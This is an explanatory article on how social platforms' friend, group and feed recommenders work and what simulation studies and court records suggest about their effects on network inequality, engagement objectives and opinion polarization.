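# Algorithms that suggest friends, groups and posts: their effects on social networks, and whose goals they serve

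## How platforms suggest people, groups and posts

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and X record who is connected to whom. They use that record to suggest people to befriend and groups to join, and to choose the posts each person sees on opening the app. Companies build these systems with machine learning, fitting models to users' past behavior to predict what users will do next. Every accepted suggestion adds a connection, and every displayed post gives two people an occasion to interact, so the systems change the network that supplies their data. Researchers, courts and regulators have tried to establish how much the systems change it, in which direction, and for whose benefit.

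A tie is a connection between two accounts. A Facebook friendship is a tie that both sides agreed to, a follow on X runs one way, and two members of the same group have a looser tie. The network structure is the pattern of all the ties (who is connected, how densely, in what clusters, and who is central).

Ana, a hypothetical user, went to university with Ben and Cai, who are also friends with each other, and the three comment on one another's posts most days. They all studied chemistry, and the tendency of similar people to connect is called homophily. Ha-Thuc and Sinha (2016), in *Learning to Rank Personalized Search Results in Professional Networks*, used homophily to tailor LinkedIn's search, reasoning that members often look for people in their own or a similar industry. Ana also knows Dina, a former colleague. They have no friends in common and write to each other about once a year.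 Their connection is a weak tie, meaning one between people who share few contacts or interact little, and it is Ana's only link to Dina's circle. Ben and Cai both know Eve, whom Ana has not met. If Ana and Eve become friends, they complete a triangle with Ben and another with Cai. The tendency of two people with a common friend to become connected is called triadic closure.

Software can add ties to Ana's network, or it can change what she sees without changing her ties. The simulation study *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) separates the two. One of its mechanisms, modelled on Facebook's "People You May Know", adds connections before anyone posts. The other shows users posts from outside their connections without changing the network. Real platforms do both at once, and the effects mix because a new friend supplies new posts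 and a post from a stranger can lead to a follow.

### Suggesting people

A friend recommender suggests accounts to befriend or follow. It cannot examine every possible pair of users. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) reports that the friendship graph of the Russian social network VK has 194 million users and 28 billion ties. That many users make almost 19 quadrillion pairs. Engineers therefore use a step that takes little computation to gather a list of candidates for each user, then a more computationally intensive step to score only those candidates.

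Friends of friends are the most obvious candidates. Twitter, now X, introduced "Who to Follow" in July 2010 and drew many of its suggestions from the accounts followed by those a user already followed. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) model this method as a two-step random walk. The walk goes from a user to a random account they follow, then to a random account which that one follows, and the method suggests the last account. They prove that, in a random network, the chance of landing on an account is very nearly proportional to its number of followers, so popular people come up more often even before the candidates are scored.

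Platforms can use address books to suggest people who may not yet be linked to the user through any chain of connections on the network. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that TikTok encourages its users to import their phone contacts and their lists of Facebook and Instagram friends, and recommends accounts from those lists.

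Snapchat's largest source of candidates is a search for similar accounts, described in *GiGL* (2025), a paper named after the company's software for learning from graphs. A model turns each account into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that accounts with similar surroundings in the network get similar numbers. A fast search then finds the accounts whose numbers are closest to Ana's, whether or not she shares a friend with them. Before this, Snapchat had mainly looked for candidates among friends of friends. The first launch of the new search raised three of the company's business metrics by between 7 and 11.6 percent. The engineers later redrew the graph to link only people who had interacted recently, because old friendships were a poorer guide to new ones. They also began to search from the embeddings of a user's friends, because searching from the user's own embedding had produced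 candidates that were too alike.

Next comes the score. The simplest is the common-neighbour count, the number of friends that two people share, which Zhu, Liem and Yueng (2020), in *The impact of common neighbor algorithm on individual friend choices*, call one of the most commonly used friend recommendation algorithms. It treats all mutual friends alike, which is a weakness. Two people who both know someone with thousands of ties may have nothing else in common, whereas two people who both know someone with five ties quite possibly move in the same small circle. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar published a score in 2003 that allows for this:

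$$\text{AA}(x,y)=\sum_{z\,\in\,N(x)\cap N(y)}\frac{1}{\ln d(z)}$$

Here N(x) is the set of x's friends, the sum runs over the friends that x and y share, and d(z), the degree of z, is the number of ties z has. A mutual friend always has at least two ties, so the logarithm is never zero.

Suppose Ben and Cai have 100 ties each and Dina has five. Eve shares Ben and Cai with Ana, while another stranger, Fay, shares only Dina. The common-neighbour count ranks Eve first, with two mutual friends to Fay's one. The Adamic–Adar score ranks Fay first, with 1/ln 5, or 0.62, to Eve's 2/ln 100, or 0.43. The two scores would be equal if Dina had ten ties. Both formulas are reasonable, but they would affect Ana's network differently. Eve would draw her further into a university circle she already belongs to, while Fay would give her a second link to a circle she now reaches only through Dina.

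VK uses Adamic–Adar as one way to gather candidates, then uses trained models to decide the final order. One of these is a graph neural network, which represents each user as a set of numbers computed partly from those of a sample of their friends and friends' friends. Utushkin and colleagues tested which information the model needs by measuring how often it ranked a suggestion that the user accepted above one that the user did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.524 with only gender, age and number of friends, 0.600 with only the numbers it had learned for each user from the graph and the log of past suggestions, and 0.628 with both. A person's place in the network therefore helps the prediction far more than their profile does. Even the best score is modest, but the test was hard because every candidate had already passed the earlier filters.

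The platform then shows a few names. Twitter typically showed three at a time, with the mutual contacts listed underneath. Users may act on a name partly because it is at the top. If Ana invites the first person on the list, engineers cannot tell from that alone whether she did so because the person was a good match or because the name came first. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) studies this problem on LinkedIn's "People You May Know" page, where millions of members see ranked suggestions every week.

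Last, the platform uses people's responses to train its model. VK's engineers trained theirs on 1.4 billion records of suggestions shown over three years. A record counts as a success if the user added the suggested friend, and as a failure if the user hid the suggestion or did nothing. The model assigns each record a probability of success, and training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for bad predictions. If the user added the friend, the penalty is 0.11 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a predicted probability of 0.1.

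This training method has two limitations. The log covers only pairs that VK showed, so if an earlier version of the system never suggested Fay to Ana, there is no record of how Ana would have responded. The label also records only whether a suggestion was accepted, not whether the two people ever spoke afterwards. Snapchat's engineers went somewhat further. They trained on friendships formed in the days after a given date, reported improvements in new friendships with messages in both directions, and suggested that training could use ignored requests and blocks.

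VK tested the new model on live traffic for two weeks. One group of users received suggestions that drew on its scores, while a control group received the old ranking. The new scores raised friend additions from recommendations by 16 percent and the number of people adding a recommended friend by 11.5 percent. Time spent in the content feed also rose by 0.28 percent, although the friend recommender is not used to rank the feed. Utushkin and colleagues attribute this increase to the new ties, because people with more friends have more to read.

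### How the objective changes the order

The objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to increase. So far it has been the chance that a user accepts a suggestion, but a company may care more about what the user does after accepting. Suppose Ana has a 0.30 chance of accepting Gil, and a friendship with him would bring her back to the app for one extra visit a month. She has a 0.10 chance of accepting Hana, who posts constantly and would bring her back for five. Ranking by acceptance would put Gil first. Expected extra visits are higher for Hana (0.10 × 5 = 0.50) than for Gil (0.30 × 1 = 0.30), so a company that ranks by visits would suggest her first. Under the second ranking, Ana will turn down more of the suggestions she gets, and a larger share of the friendships she forms will be with heavy users of the app.

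*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes the score LinkedIn's recommender gives each candidate as a prediction of whether the viewer will connect with them and how much the two will then interact. The paper redacts the exact formula, so outsiders don't know how the two predictions are weighted. The weighting can matter a good deal. Research on social networks inside companies, reviewed in *Beyond Personalization* (2019), found that recommending people raised retention and engagement (measured activity, such as clicks, comments, accepted invitations and time spent) among newcomers. The most effective ranking put the most active users first, ahead of those with the strongest signs of a connection to the newcomer. A newcomer who wanted to find close colleagues would have ordered that list differently from a company that wanted the newcomer to return.

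### Suggesting groups

The same methods can recommend groups. Engineers add each group to the network as a second kind of point and link it to its members. Utushkin and colleagues note that their method also applies to networks of users and items. Items usually come with informative content, such as a group's name, description and posts, while user profiles contain little useful information.

Candidate groups can come from those that Ana's friends have joined, or from groups that share members with one of hers. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If Ana's running club has 40 members, a cycling group has 60, and 20 people belong to both, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. Snapchat uses this index to link short videos that the same people watched. A model then scores each candidate group by the chance that Ana will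 join, or that she will join and take part, depending on the objective.

Joining a suggested group changes a person's network more abruptly than adding a suggested friend. If Ana joins a group of 500, she gains loose ties to 500 people at once, most of them strangers, and her feed can start showing the group's posts in place of others.

### Ranking the feed

Feed ranking scores and orders posts, which determines whose posts a person sees. It follows the same plan as friend recommendation but has much less time to run. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that starts with an index of more than a billion items. The system keeps only those that someone in the member's network wrote, shared or reacted to, which leaves tens of thousands, and scores them within about 120 milliseconds. It then passes a few hundred to a larger model that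 sets the order.

The first model predicts the probability of three actions: a click, a contribution (a like, comment or share) and a long dwell, meaning that the member lingers on the post. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=w_1\,P(\text{click})+w_2\,P(\text{contribution})+w_3\,P(\text{long dwell})$$

According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), the larger model also weights the actions it predicts and combines them, and LinkedIn then applies more business rules to the list. This method is common on other platforms. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recreates a ranker from the design in X's published code, and this ranker combines predicted replies, reposts, likes and quotes into one score.

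In an invented example, a click has a weight of 1, a contribution 5 and a long dwell 2. A post by Ben has predicted probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 for these actions, so it scores 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.75. A post by Dina, with 0.20, 0.01 and 0.20, scores 0.65 and ranks below it. If the company cuts the weight on contributions from 5 to 1, Ben's post falls to 0.55 and Dina's to 0.61, so Dina's ranks first even though neither the posts nor Ana has changed. Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favor comments and exchanges among friends.

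The predictions depend heavily on past contact between reader and author. LinkedIn counts how often a member has liked, commented on, clicked or lingered over each author's posts, sorts these counts by recency, and feeds them into the model. When Gupta and colleagues removed the features that describe the relation between reader and author, the first model became 7.86 percent worse at finding the posts that the larger model would rank highest.

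*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a simulated ranker simple enough to understand. It gives a weight of 0.28 to a post's freshness, 0.25 to whether the user follows the author, 0.16 to the post's topic, and a combined 0.23 to the user's past likes and comments on the author's posts. Of that 0.23, 0.08 goes to a version that discounts older activity.

A ranker of this kind can strengthen some ties and let others lapse. Suppose Ana likes two of Ben's posts this week and doesn't open Dina's. Next week Ben's posts score a little higher, so Ana sees more of them and has more chances to like them. Dina's posts appear further down the feed, where Ana rarely scrolls, so they get no new likes from her to raise their score. After some months, Ana interacts with Ben more than before and no longer interacts with Dina, though they are still listed as friends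 and nobody at the company decided to end the tie. Engineers add some features that counter this effect. LinkedIn gives fresh posts a bonus to encourage exploration, and the simulated ranker counts past likes on a logarithmic scale, so the twentieth like adds much less than the first. It's impossible to tell from the formula alone how strong the loop is in practice, because Ana may simply like Ben more.

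### From friends' posts to strangers' posts

A feed can also show posts from outside a person's ties. Meta calls posts from accounts that a user has neither befriended nor followed "unconnected content," and they now make up much of what people see in its apps. Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to January 2025 data cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Over the previous two years, these shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Reels, short videos from strangers that an algorithm selects, took up much of the difference.

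These figures come from Meta's own exhibits and suited its defence against the Federal Trade Commission, which accused the company of monopolising a market for keeping up with friends. Meta argued that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time, and the court ruled in its favour in November 2025.

Newer figures show the same trend but measure it differently. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) counts views of posts in Facebook's main feed in the United States, excluding advertisements and anything watched elsewhere in the app. In the second quarter of 2026, friends accounted for 20.2 percent of views, joined groups for 14.6 percent, followed public accounts for 14.8 percent and unconnected posts for 36.6 percent, with the rest in a miscellaneous category. Five years earlier, family and friends accounted for 57 percent, according to figures published with Meta's *Introducing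 the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). The trend is not perfectly steady, as the unconnected share was higher in the first quarter of 2026, at 39.0 percent. It is also not universal. Gupta and colleagues report that members' own networks still account for more than 70 percent of what LinkedIn's feed shows.

The court identified six causes, and better recommendation software was only one of them. With smartphones, friends moved their conversations into group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists grew stale as they filled with people users had known a decade earlier. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and showed that a feed could work without friends. Social norms also turned against public posting, which left fewer friends' posts to show. By Meta's internal account, the supply of these posts was running out, which makes it harder to attribute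 their decline in the feed to an algorithm alone.

Social ties still influence this kind of feed, though less visibly. *ConnectionMind* (2026) describes a system at Meta that uses a person's social connections to choose videos for them. In a test on tens of millions of users, it raised watch time by 0.43 percent and the number of viewing sessions by 0.22 percent. Posts from outside a person's network matter most to people with few ties. When LinkedIn improved its selection of suggested posts, revenue rose 0.8 percent overall and 3.29 percent in a group of members with few connections and few posts to see, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025).

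### The parties and their goals

Ana, the user who receives the suggestions, may want to find old friends, learn something or pass ten pleasant minutes. Her clicks are imperfect evidence of these wishes. Companies often argue that engagement and satisfaction go together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said engagement can fall by half when users switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction also drops sharply. Mosseri was speaking while Australia considered forcing platforms to offer that option, so the company had an interest in making this argument.

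The person suggested also has interests. If a platform suggests Eve to Ana, Eve may be glad to hear from her, or may have spent years avoiding her. *MODE* (2026), a paper on platforms that match people with each other, separates the direct effect of a user's own list of suggestions from the indirect effect of the lists that other users see. Its method prioritizes direct effects because users can see their own lists but not anyone else's. This is a sensible guide to how satisfied users will be with the platform, but a weaker guide to their interests, because appearing on Ana's list affects Eve whether or not she knows about it.

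Meta earns money from attention. It took in 161 billion dollars from advertising in 2024, and it reports time spent to its investors. In October 2026 it announced that time per Instagram user had reached a record and that ranking improvements had raised time on Instagram Reels by more than 4 percent in one quarter, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*. Advertisers want the attention of people who are likely to respond. Meta auctions them places in each feed, charges less for advertisements that the viewer will probably find relevant, and adjusts the number of advertisements for each person. Advertisers' interests differ a little from users' interests. In a Facebook experiment that the court described, people who saw no advertisements spent 7 percent more time on the platform.

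Platforms can affect people who don't use them. When Ana uploads her address book, she gives the platform the phone numbers of people who may never have opened an account. A false rumour that spreads through a town's groups can harm residents who use no social platform. The training data contains no clicks or accepted invitations from these people, so a model that learns only from those records gives their interests no weight unless engineers account for them in some other way.

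## What models predict when software suggests ties

Researchers use models to study how friend recommenders change the growth of a social network, because nobody can rerun the history of Facebook or Twitter without its recommender. They create a population of simulated people and write rules for who arrives, whom newcomers meet, whom the software suggests, who accepts, and whether old ties end. They then run the rules with and without suggestions and compare the resulting networks. A few of these models are simple enough to solve with algebra, but most run as computer simulations.

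A model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, and under which conditions, but not whether the mechanism operates on a real platform or how strong it is there, because the researchers chose the model's rules. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that they had not tested their simulations on real data. They add that recommendation algorithms and their data are generally proprietary, which often leaves outsiders with no method other than simulation.

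### Which groups gain visibility

In 2018 Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau published a model of what they called an algorithmic glass ceiling. A glass ceiling is a barrier that lowers one group's chances of advancing, for reasons unrelated to any relevant characteristic, and that grows more severe toward the top. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) summarizes the model's rules. Each newcomer to the network is red or blue, with red the smaller group. The newcomer either picks an existing member at random or copies one of an existing member's ties. Copying favors people who already have many ties, because they have more ties to copy. The newcomer always accepts someone of the same color, only sometimes accepts someone of the other color, and tries again until a tie forms.

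Suppose that 30 percent of newcomers are red, that newcomers copy existing ties half of the time, and that they accept people of the other color half of the time. If nobody copied, red members would receive about 26 percent of new ties, because most newcomers are blue and turn down half of the red people they meet. With copying, their share settles at about 23 percent, because later newcomers can't copy the ties that red members failed to get.

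Stoica and her co-authors proved that the smaller group falls short in this way, and that the shortfall grows when a recommender supplies some of the ties. Their recommender uses a two-step random walk, the method that Su and colleagues used to model Twitter's suggestions. The walk ignores color, but it follows ties that earlier newcomers formed with color in mind. The red share also shrinks among more popular members, because the number of members with a given count of ties falls faster for red than for blue as the count rises.

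The researchers compared this with data from Instagram, collected in 2014, before the app began suggesting accounts. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports the figures. Women made up 54 percent of the 550,000 users in the sample, but 48 percent of the accounts with at least ten connections, where a connection meant a like or a comment. The researchers then calculated whom two common algorithms would have suggested. Women made up 36 percent of the accounts that Adamic–Adar would have suggested at least ten times, and 30 percent under the random walk. (Martineau words these figures as the percentage of women who reached each level. But the figures for men and women add up to 100, and The Morning Paper describes the chart as women's share of accounts at each level.)

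Women were the majority on Instagram, so group size can't explain why they were at a disadvantage. The likely cause is unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favored other women by a factor of only 1.1. People may also follow an account because its pictures are good, and the model doesn't measure quality. According to the summary, though, quality is presumably the same with or without suggestions, so it can't explain why suggestions widen the gap. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the original gap was unfair. The Instagram result is also a calculation of who would have been suggested, and no user saw or accepted those suggestions.

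A minority can also gain from suggestions. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) started with a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They relabelled some users and redirected some ties to vary group sizes and homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions of people two steps away and accepted one on average. The researchers measured the minority's exposure, which is its share of all suggestions. A homophilic minority received more exposure than its share of the population, and its advantage grew over time. A heterophilic minority, whose members connect mostly with the other group, received slightly less than its share. How users chose among the suggestions made little difference.

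The red minority in the glass-ceiling model is homophilic too, but it loses because the two studies define homophily differently. In the glass-ceiling model, homophily is a preference for one's own group, equally strong in both groups. This favors the majority because there are more blue people to meet. In the example above, blue newcomers end up with about 85 percent of their ties inside their own group, and red newcomers with only about 42 percent. Fabbri and colleagues instead set the share of ties that stay inside each group, at 90 percent for each when both groups are homophilic. If everyone made the same number of ties, a minority of 30 percent would then receive 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 percent, of them, so an equal share of in-group ties favors the minority.

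The majority's behavior turns out to matter most in Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. Their simulated networks grow by a rule that combines popularity with homophily:

$$P(i\to j)=\frac{h_{ij}\,k_j}{\sum_l h_{il}\,k_l}$$

Here P(i→j) is the chance that person i follows person j, k is the number of followers j already has, and h is the strength of attraction between their groups. If h is 0.8 within the majority and 0.2 from the majority to the minority, a majority member is twice as likely to follow a majority account with ten followers as a minority account with twenty.

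Espín-Noboa and colleagues ranked everyone with two algorithms, Twitter's "Who to Follow" and PageRank, which gives people a high score if others with high scores link to them. Minorities were under-represented in the top ranks when the majority preferred to connect with its own group, roughly in proportion when it had no preference, and over-represented when it preferred to connect with the minority. A minority that was scarce in the top 5 percent usually stayed scarce as the list grew longer, until it covered most of the network. The researchers suggest that minorities facing a majority that prefers its own group could gain visibility by connecting more with one another. They concede that this may work among scientists who cite each other and fail elsewhere. It would also leave the people disadvantaged by a ranking to correct it.

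Ferrara and colleagues grew networks of 1,000 people by the same rule and then applied suggestions for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone added the top suggestion and dropped one existing tie at random. The researchers defined visibility as the minority's share of the top tenth of accounts by PageRank. When both groups were heterophilic, the three recommenders that follow chains of ties lowered the minority's visibility. The minority started near the top, consistent with the earlier finding about heterophilic majorities, but repeated suggestions eroded that advantage.

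Small differences in homophily can reverse the result. When both groups had a homophily of 0.8, the same three recommenders strengthened ties to the majority. When the minority's homophily was 0.9 and the majority's 0.7, the recommenders could add ties within the minority and raise its visibility. To forecast the effect on a real platform, researchers would need to know both values to within about a tenth and know that they stay constant over time.

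A group's gain may also go to very few of its members. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' networks, a homophilic minority made up 10 percent of users. After five rounds with the recommenders that had the strongest effects, the most-followed 1 percent of that minority received more than 75 percent of its exposure. Adamic–Adar concentrated exposure more slowly, but a fifth of users still received three quarters of it. Ferrara and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one person has them all. Four of their five recommenders raised it. The exception was Node2Vec, which suggests people whose embeddings are similar and so depends less on how many followers they have.

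Software that orders its suggestions at random can still show some people more often than others. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) shows that items can have equal exposure within every list but unequal exposure overall, because some are candidates for many more lists than others. If Eve is a friend of a friend to 1,000 people and Fay to 20, Eve will appear far more often even if the software shuffles every list.

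### Effects that arrive late

In the simulations by Fabbri, Ferrara and their colleagues, software creates every new tie. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, added suggestions to a network that also grows without them. They extended the Jackson–Rogers model, in which each newcomer forms ties in two phases. The newcomer first meets strangers and connects with some of them, more often with those with similar traits, and then meets friends of these new contacts and connects with some of them. The researchers added a third phase, in which everyone, including long-standing members, receives a suggestion and has an even chance of accepting it.

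Five newcomers join the simulated network at each step, and suggestions start at step 50 and stop at step 100, 200 or 400. The researchers compared each run with one that had no suggestions. One recommender suggests a random friend of a friend. While it was on, ties were spread more equally than in the run without suggestions, as measured by the Gini coefficient. After it was switched off, inequality rose well above the level in that run.

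The rise comes from the difference between members who joined before the suggestions stopped and those who joined after. While the suggestions continue, all members keep gaining ties, and the gaps between them narrow because random friend-of-friend suggestions favor popular people less than the model's other processes do. When the suggestions stop, existing members keep the ties they have accumulated, but newcomers get only the ties they can form in the first two phases. As more newcomers arrive, the older members become a shrinking minority with far more ties than everyone else.

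Suppose that 100 members have ten ties each, and that suggestions raise this to 30 each. The Gini coefficient is 0 both before and after. The suggestions then stop, and 300 newcomers arrive who form ten ties each. For simplicity, assume the original members gain none. They are now a quarter of the population and hold half of the ties. The coefficient has risen to 0.25, although nobody has lost a tie and the suggestions stopped before the newcomers arrived.

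This result depends on people keeping their old ties. When Zhang and colleagues instead assumed, as Ferrara and colleagues did, that each accepted suggestion replaces an existing tie, the delayed effect on inequality was smaller. The better assumption depends on what a tie represents. Accumulating ties fit Facebook friend lists, which include people users no longer talk to. If a tie means regular contact, replacement is more plausible because attention is limited.

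Suggestions also have indirect effects. Suppose the software introduces Ben to Fay, and they become friends. Gil joins later, meets Ben without the software's help, and meets Fay through him. The software never suggested Fay to Gil, but they might not have met without its earlier suggestion. Zhang and colleagues call the tie between Gil and Fay a mediated edge. The longer the suggestions ran, the larger the share of friend-of-friend ties that were mediated, and that share stayed constant after the suggestions ended. To isolate the effect, the researchers ran a version of the model in which newcomers could not meet people through suggested ties. Homophily then returned more quickly to the level it would have had without any suggestions.

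Their second recommender, which suggests people with similar traits, raised both homophily and clustering (the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another), and these effects faded after it stopped. It increased inequality from the start because it favored a small set of people who scored as similar to almost everyone.

The estimated effect of suggestions can also depend on the comparison used. Clustering fell over time in Zhang and colleagues' network even without suggestions. A researcher who compared the network before and after friend-of-friend suggestions would overestimate their effect on clustering by about a factor of two. The same researcher would conclude that the recommender based on traits reduced clustering, when it had kept clustering higher than it would otherwise have been. A simulated experiment that gave suggestions to a random half of the members underestimated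 inequality among those who received them, even after a correction for interference, meaning that suggestions to one group also change the other group's ties.

The friend-of-friend result seems to conflict with Ferrara and colleagues' finding that all five of their recommenders increased clustering. Most of the difference comes from how the software chooses among friends of friends. Zhang and colleagues' recommender picks one at random, so it often suggests someone with whom the user shares a single friend. Ferrara and colleagues' version picks the person the user can reach by the most two-step paths, and a tie to that person can close several triangles. Zhang and colleagues point out that Adamic–Adar increases clustering for the same reason.

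### How a weaker tie can push opinions apart

The models so far are about who is connected to whom. To study polarization, researchers add a rule for how people change their opinions. A common one is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has an innate opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that others can influence. Opinions run from −1 to 1. At each step, everyone's expressed opinion becomes a weighted average of their own innate opinion and the expressed opinions of their contacts:

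$$z_i=\frac{s_i+\sum_j w_{ij}z_j}{1+\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here s is the innate opinion, z the expressed opinion, and w the weight of a tie, which represents how much two people interact. The opinions settle at

$$z=(I+L)^{-1}s$$

where z and s now list everyone's opinions, I is the identity matrix, and L, the Laplacian, is a table of the ties. Each person's total tie weight is on its diagonal, and the negative of each tie weight is elsewhere.

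Suppose a network consists of Ana, whose innate opinion is +1, and Dina, whose innate opinion is −1, connected by a tie of weight w. Their expressed opinions settle at 1/(1+2w) and −1/(1+2w). Polarization in this model is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, here 2/(1+2w)². Disagreement is the squared difference between connected people's opinions times the weight of their tie, here 4w/(1+2w)².

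| Tie weight | Ana's opinion | Dina's opinion | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Cutting the tie removes all disagreement, because the measure of disagreement includes only differences between people who interact. It also raises polarization ninefold, because each woman loses the contact that moderated her views. A platform that measured its success by how rarely users saw opinions they disliked would count this as an improvement.

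Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, used this model to study the filter bubble, the activist Eli Pariser's term for the narrow range of views that personalized software may show people. They added a "network administrator" that adjusts how much each pair of users interacts, as a feed ranker might. Its goal is to reduce disagreement, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. It can change the tie weights only up to a set limit, and it must keep each person's total interaction constant, so it can only shift attention from one contact to another. Users' opinions settle, the administrator adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes.

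Chitra and Musco ran this model on two small networks, one of 548 Twitter users who discussed an election in Delhi and one of 556 members of Reddit's politics forum. When the administrator could change the weights by up to half (in a measure based on squared changes), polarization rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit. The administrator's goal was to reduce disagreement, but on Reddit disagreement also rose unless the allowed change was more than about 70 percent.

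This can happen with Ana and Dina, whose opinions are 0.33 and −0.33 when their tie has a weight of 1. If the platform halves the weight, disagreement drops at once from 0.44 to 0.22. But the two women now influence each other less, so their opinions drift apart to 0.50 and −0.50, and disagreement rises to 0.50, higher than at the start. An administrator who considers only current opinions will keep making this mistake. The tie has to fall below a quarter of its original weight before disagreement ends up lower than at the start.

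The 700-fold increase is less alarming given how low polarization started. Polarization in this measure can't exceed the number of people, which is 556 in the Reddit network, so it must have started below 0.8, with almost everyone in the model in agreement. The innate opinions are also rough estimates. Chitra and Musco obtained them by scoring the sentiment of users' posts and applying the formula in reverse.

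They show algebraically why such agreement can be fragile. They consider two equal groups with innate opinions of +1 and −1, and random ties both within and between the groups. If each person has on average c ties to the other group, polarization per person is about 1/(1+2c)², the same expression as for Ana and Dina. It is 0.002 with ten such ties, 0.008 with five and 0.11 with one. The formula does not include the number of ties inside each group, so only ties between the groups reduce polarization. Losing the first few of these raises polarization far less than losing most of them.

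Chitra and Musco also tried penalizing the administrator for concentrating its changes on a few ties. Polarization then rose by at most 4 percent and disagreement by at most 5 percent. The large effects therefore depend on letting the software strengthen or weaken some ties very sharply, and on the assumption that people always move toward the opinions they encounter.

### Similar opinions or similar friends

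The administrator in that model acts on opinions directly, but a friend recommender may have no information about them. Fernando Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin used a model in 2021 to show that polarization can still emerge when software favors connecting people who share many contacts. These suggestions build dense clusters whose members influence mainly one another, so the clusters' opinions diverge even though nobody set out to avoid the other side. Some versions of the model also include people who react against opposing views instead of moving toward them. In these mixed populations, connecting people with few contacts in common made opinions more moderate.

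In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) modeled a recommender that can use shared contacts, similar opinions or a mixture of the two. The team includes Santos, and their model is the same as the 2021 one when opinions have no weight. At each step, everyone accepts one suggestion and drops a random tie, and then everyone's contacts influence their opinion. The researchers varied the mixture and the strength of each criterion, which determines how much more often the software picks a very similar person than a slightly similar one.

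Software that suggested ties based on either similar opinions or shared contacts produced polarization when it relied on the criterion strongly enough. Relying on similar opinions led to two camps of about equal size with no ties between them, while relying on shared contacts led to one large majority and many small, isolated groups. Suggestions based on shared contacts also had to be stronger to break up the network. The most moderate outcome came from combining the criteria. When the software strongly favored similar opinions but also gave some weight to shared contacts, with only a weak preference for people who shared many of them, the network stayed in one piece and the average opinion was less extreme.

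In this model, people who reach consensus can end up near an extreme. Opinions can grow stronger as people reinforce one another, up to a limit of 10 in either direction, and with the researchers' settings, a connected network that agrees settles at about 9.95 from neutral. Polarization, which they measure as the standard deviation of opinions, is then zero, so they also report radicalization, the average distance from neutral. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, however, expressed opinions always have the same average as innate ones, so a well-connected network with two balanced sides settles near the middle. Whether "reduced polarization" means that opinions became more moderate therefore depends on which model the researchers used.

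A recommender's effect also depends on the starting network. Federico Cinus and co-authors combined several friend recommenders with two different rules for how opinions change. According to Fabbri and colleagues' summary of the work, recommenders can help create echo chambers and polarization if the network is already highly homophilic. Cinus and co-authors also found that when echo chambers already existed, the recommender had almost no effect. A platform that switched off its suggestions at that point could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that they had never done any harm.

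Models also give conflicting results for triadic closure, the principle behind most friend recommenders. Dantas Franco and colleagues cite two studies in which it makes groups less segregated and one in which it increases the homophily seen in people's ties. The effect depends largely on which triangles close, since a friend of Dina's would link Ana to another circle, whereas a friend of Ben's would not. When people accept both kinds of suggestion equally, closing triangles can mix the groups. Zhang and colleagues note that the models in which suggestions increase segregation tend to assume that people prefer to accept members of their own group. They also note that triadic closure can leave a network less segregated than it was originally but more segregated than if it had gained random ties instead.

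### Simulated users that write their own posts

All these models represent each person with a few numbers. In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg instead built a minimal platform and filled it with simulated users whose behavior came from a large language model. Each user had a profile, read posts, and decided what to write, what to repost and whom to follow. These decisions produced a network that had partisan clusters and a small elite with most of the followers, and that tended to amplify the most partisan users.

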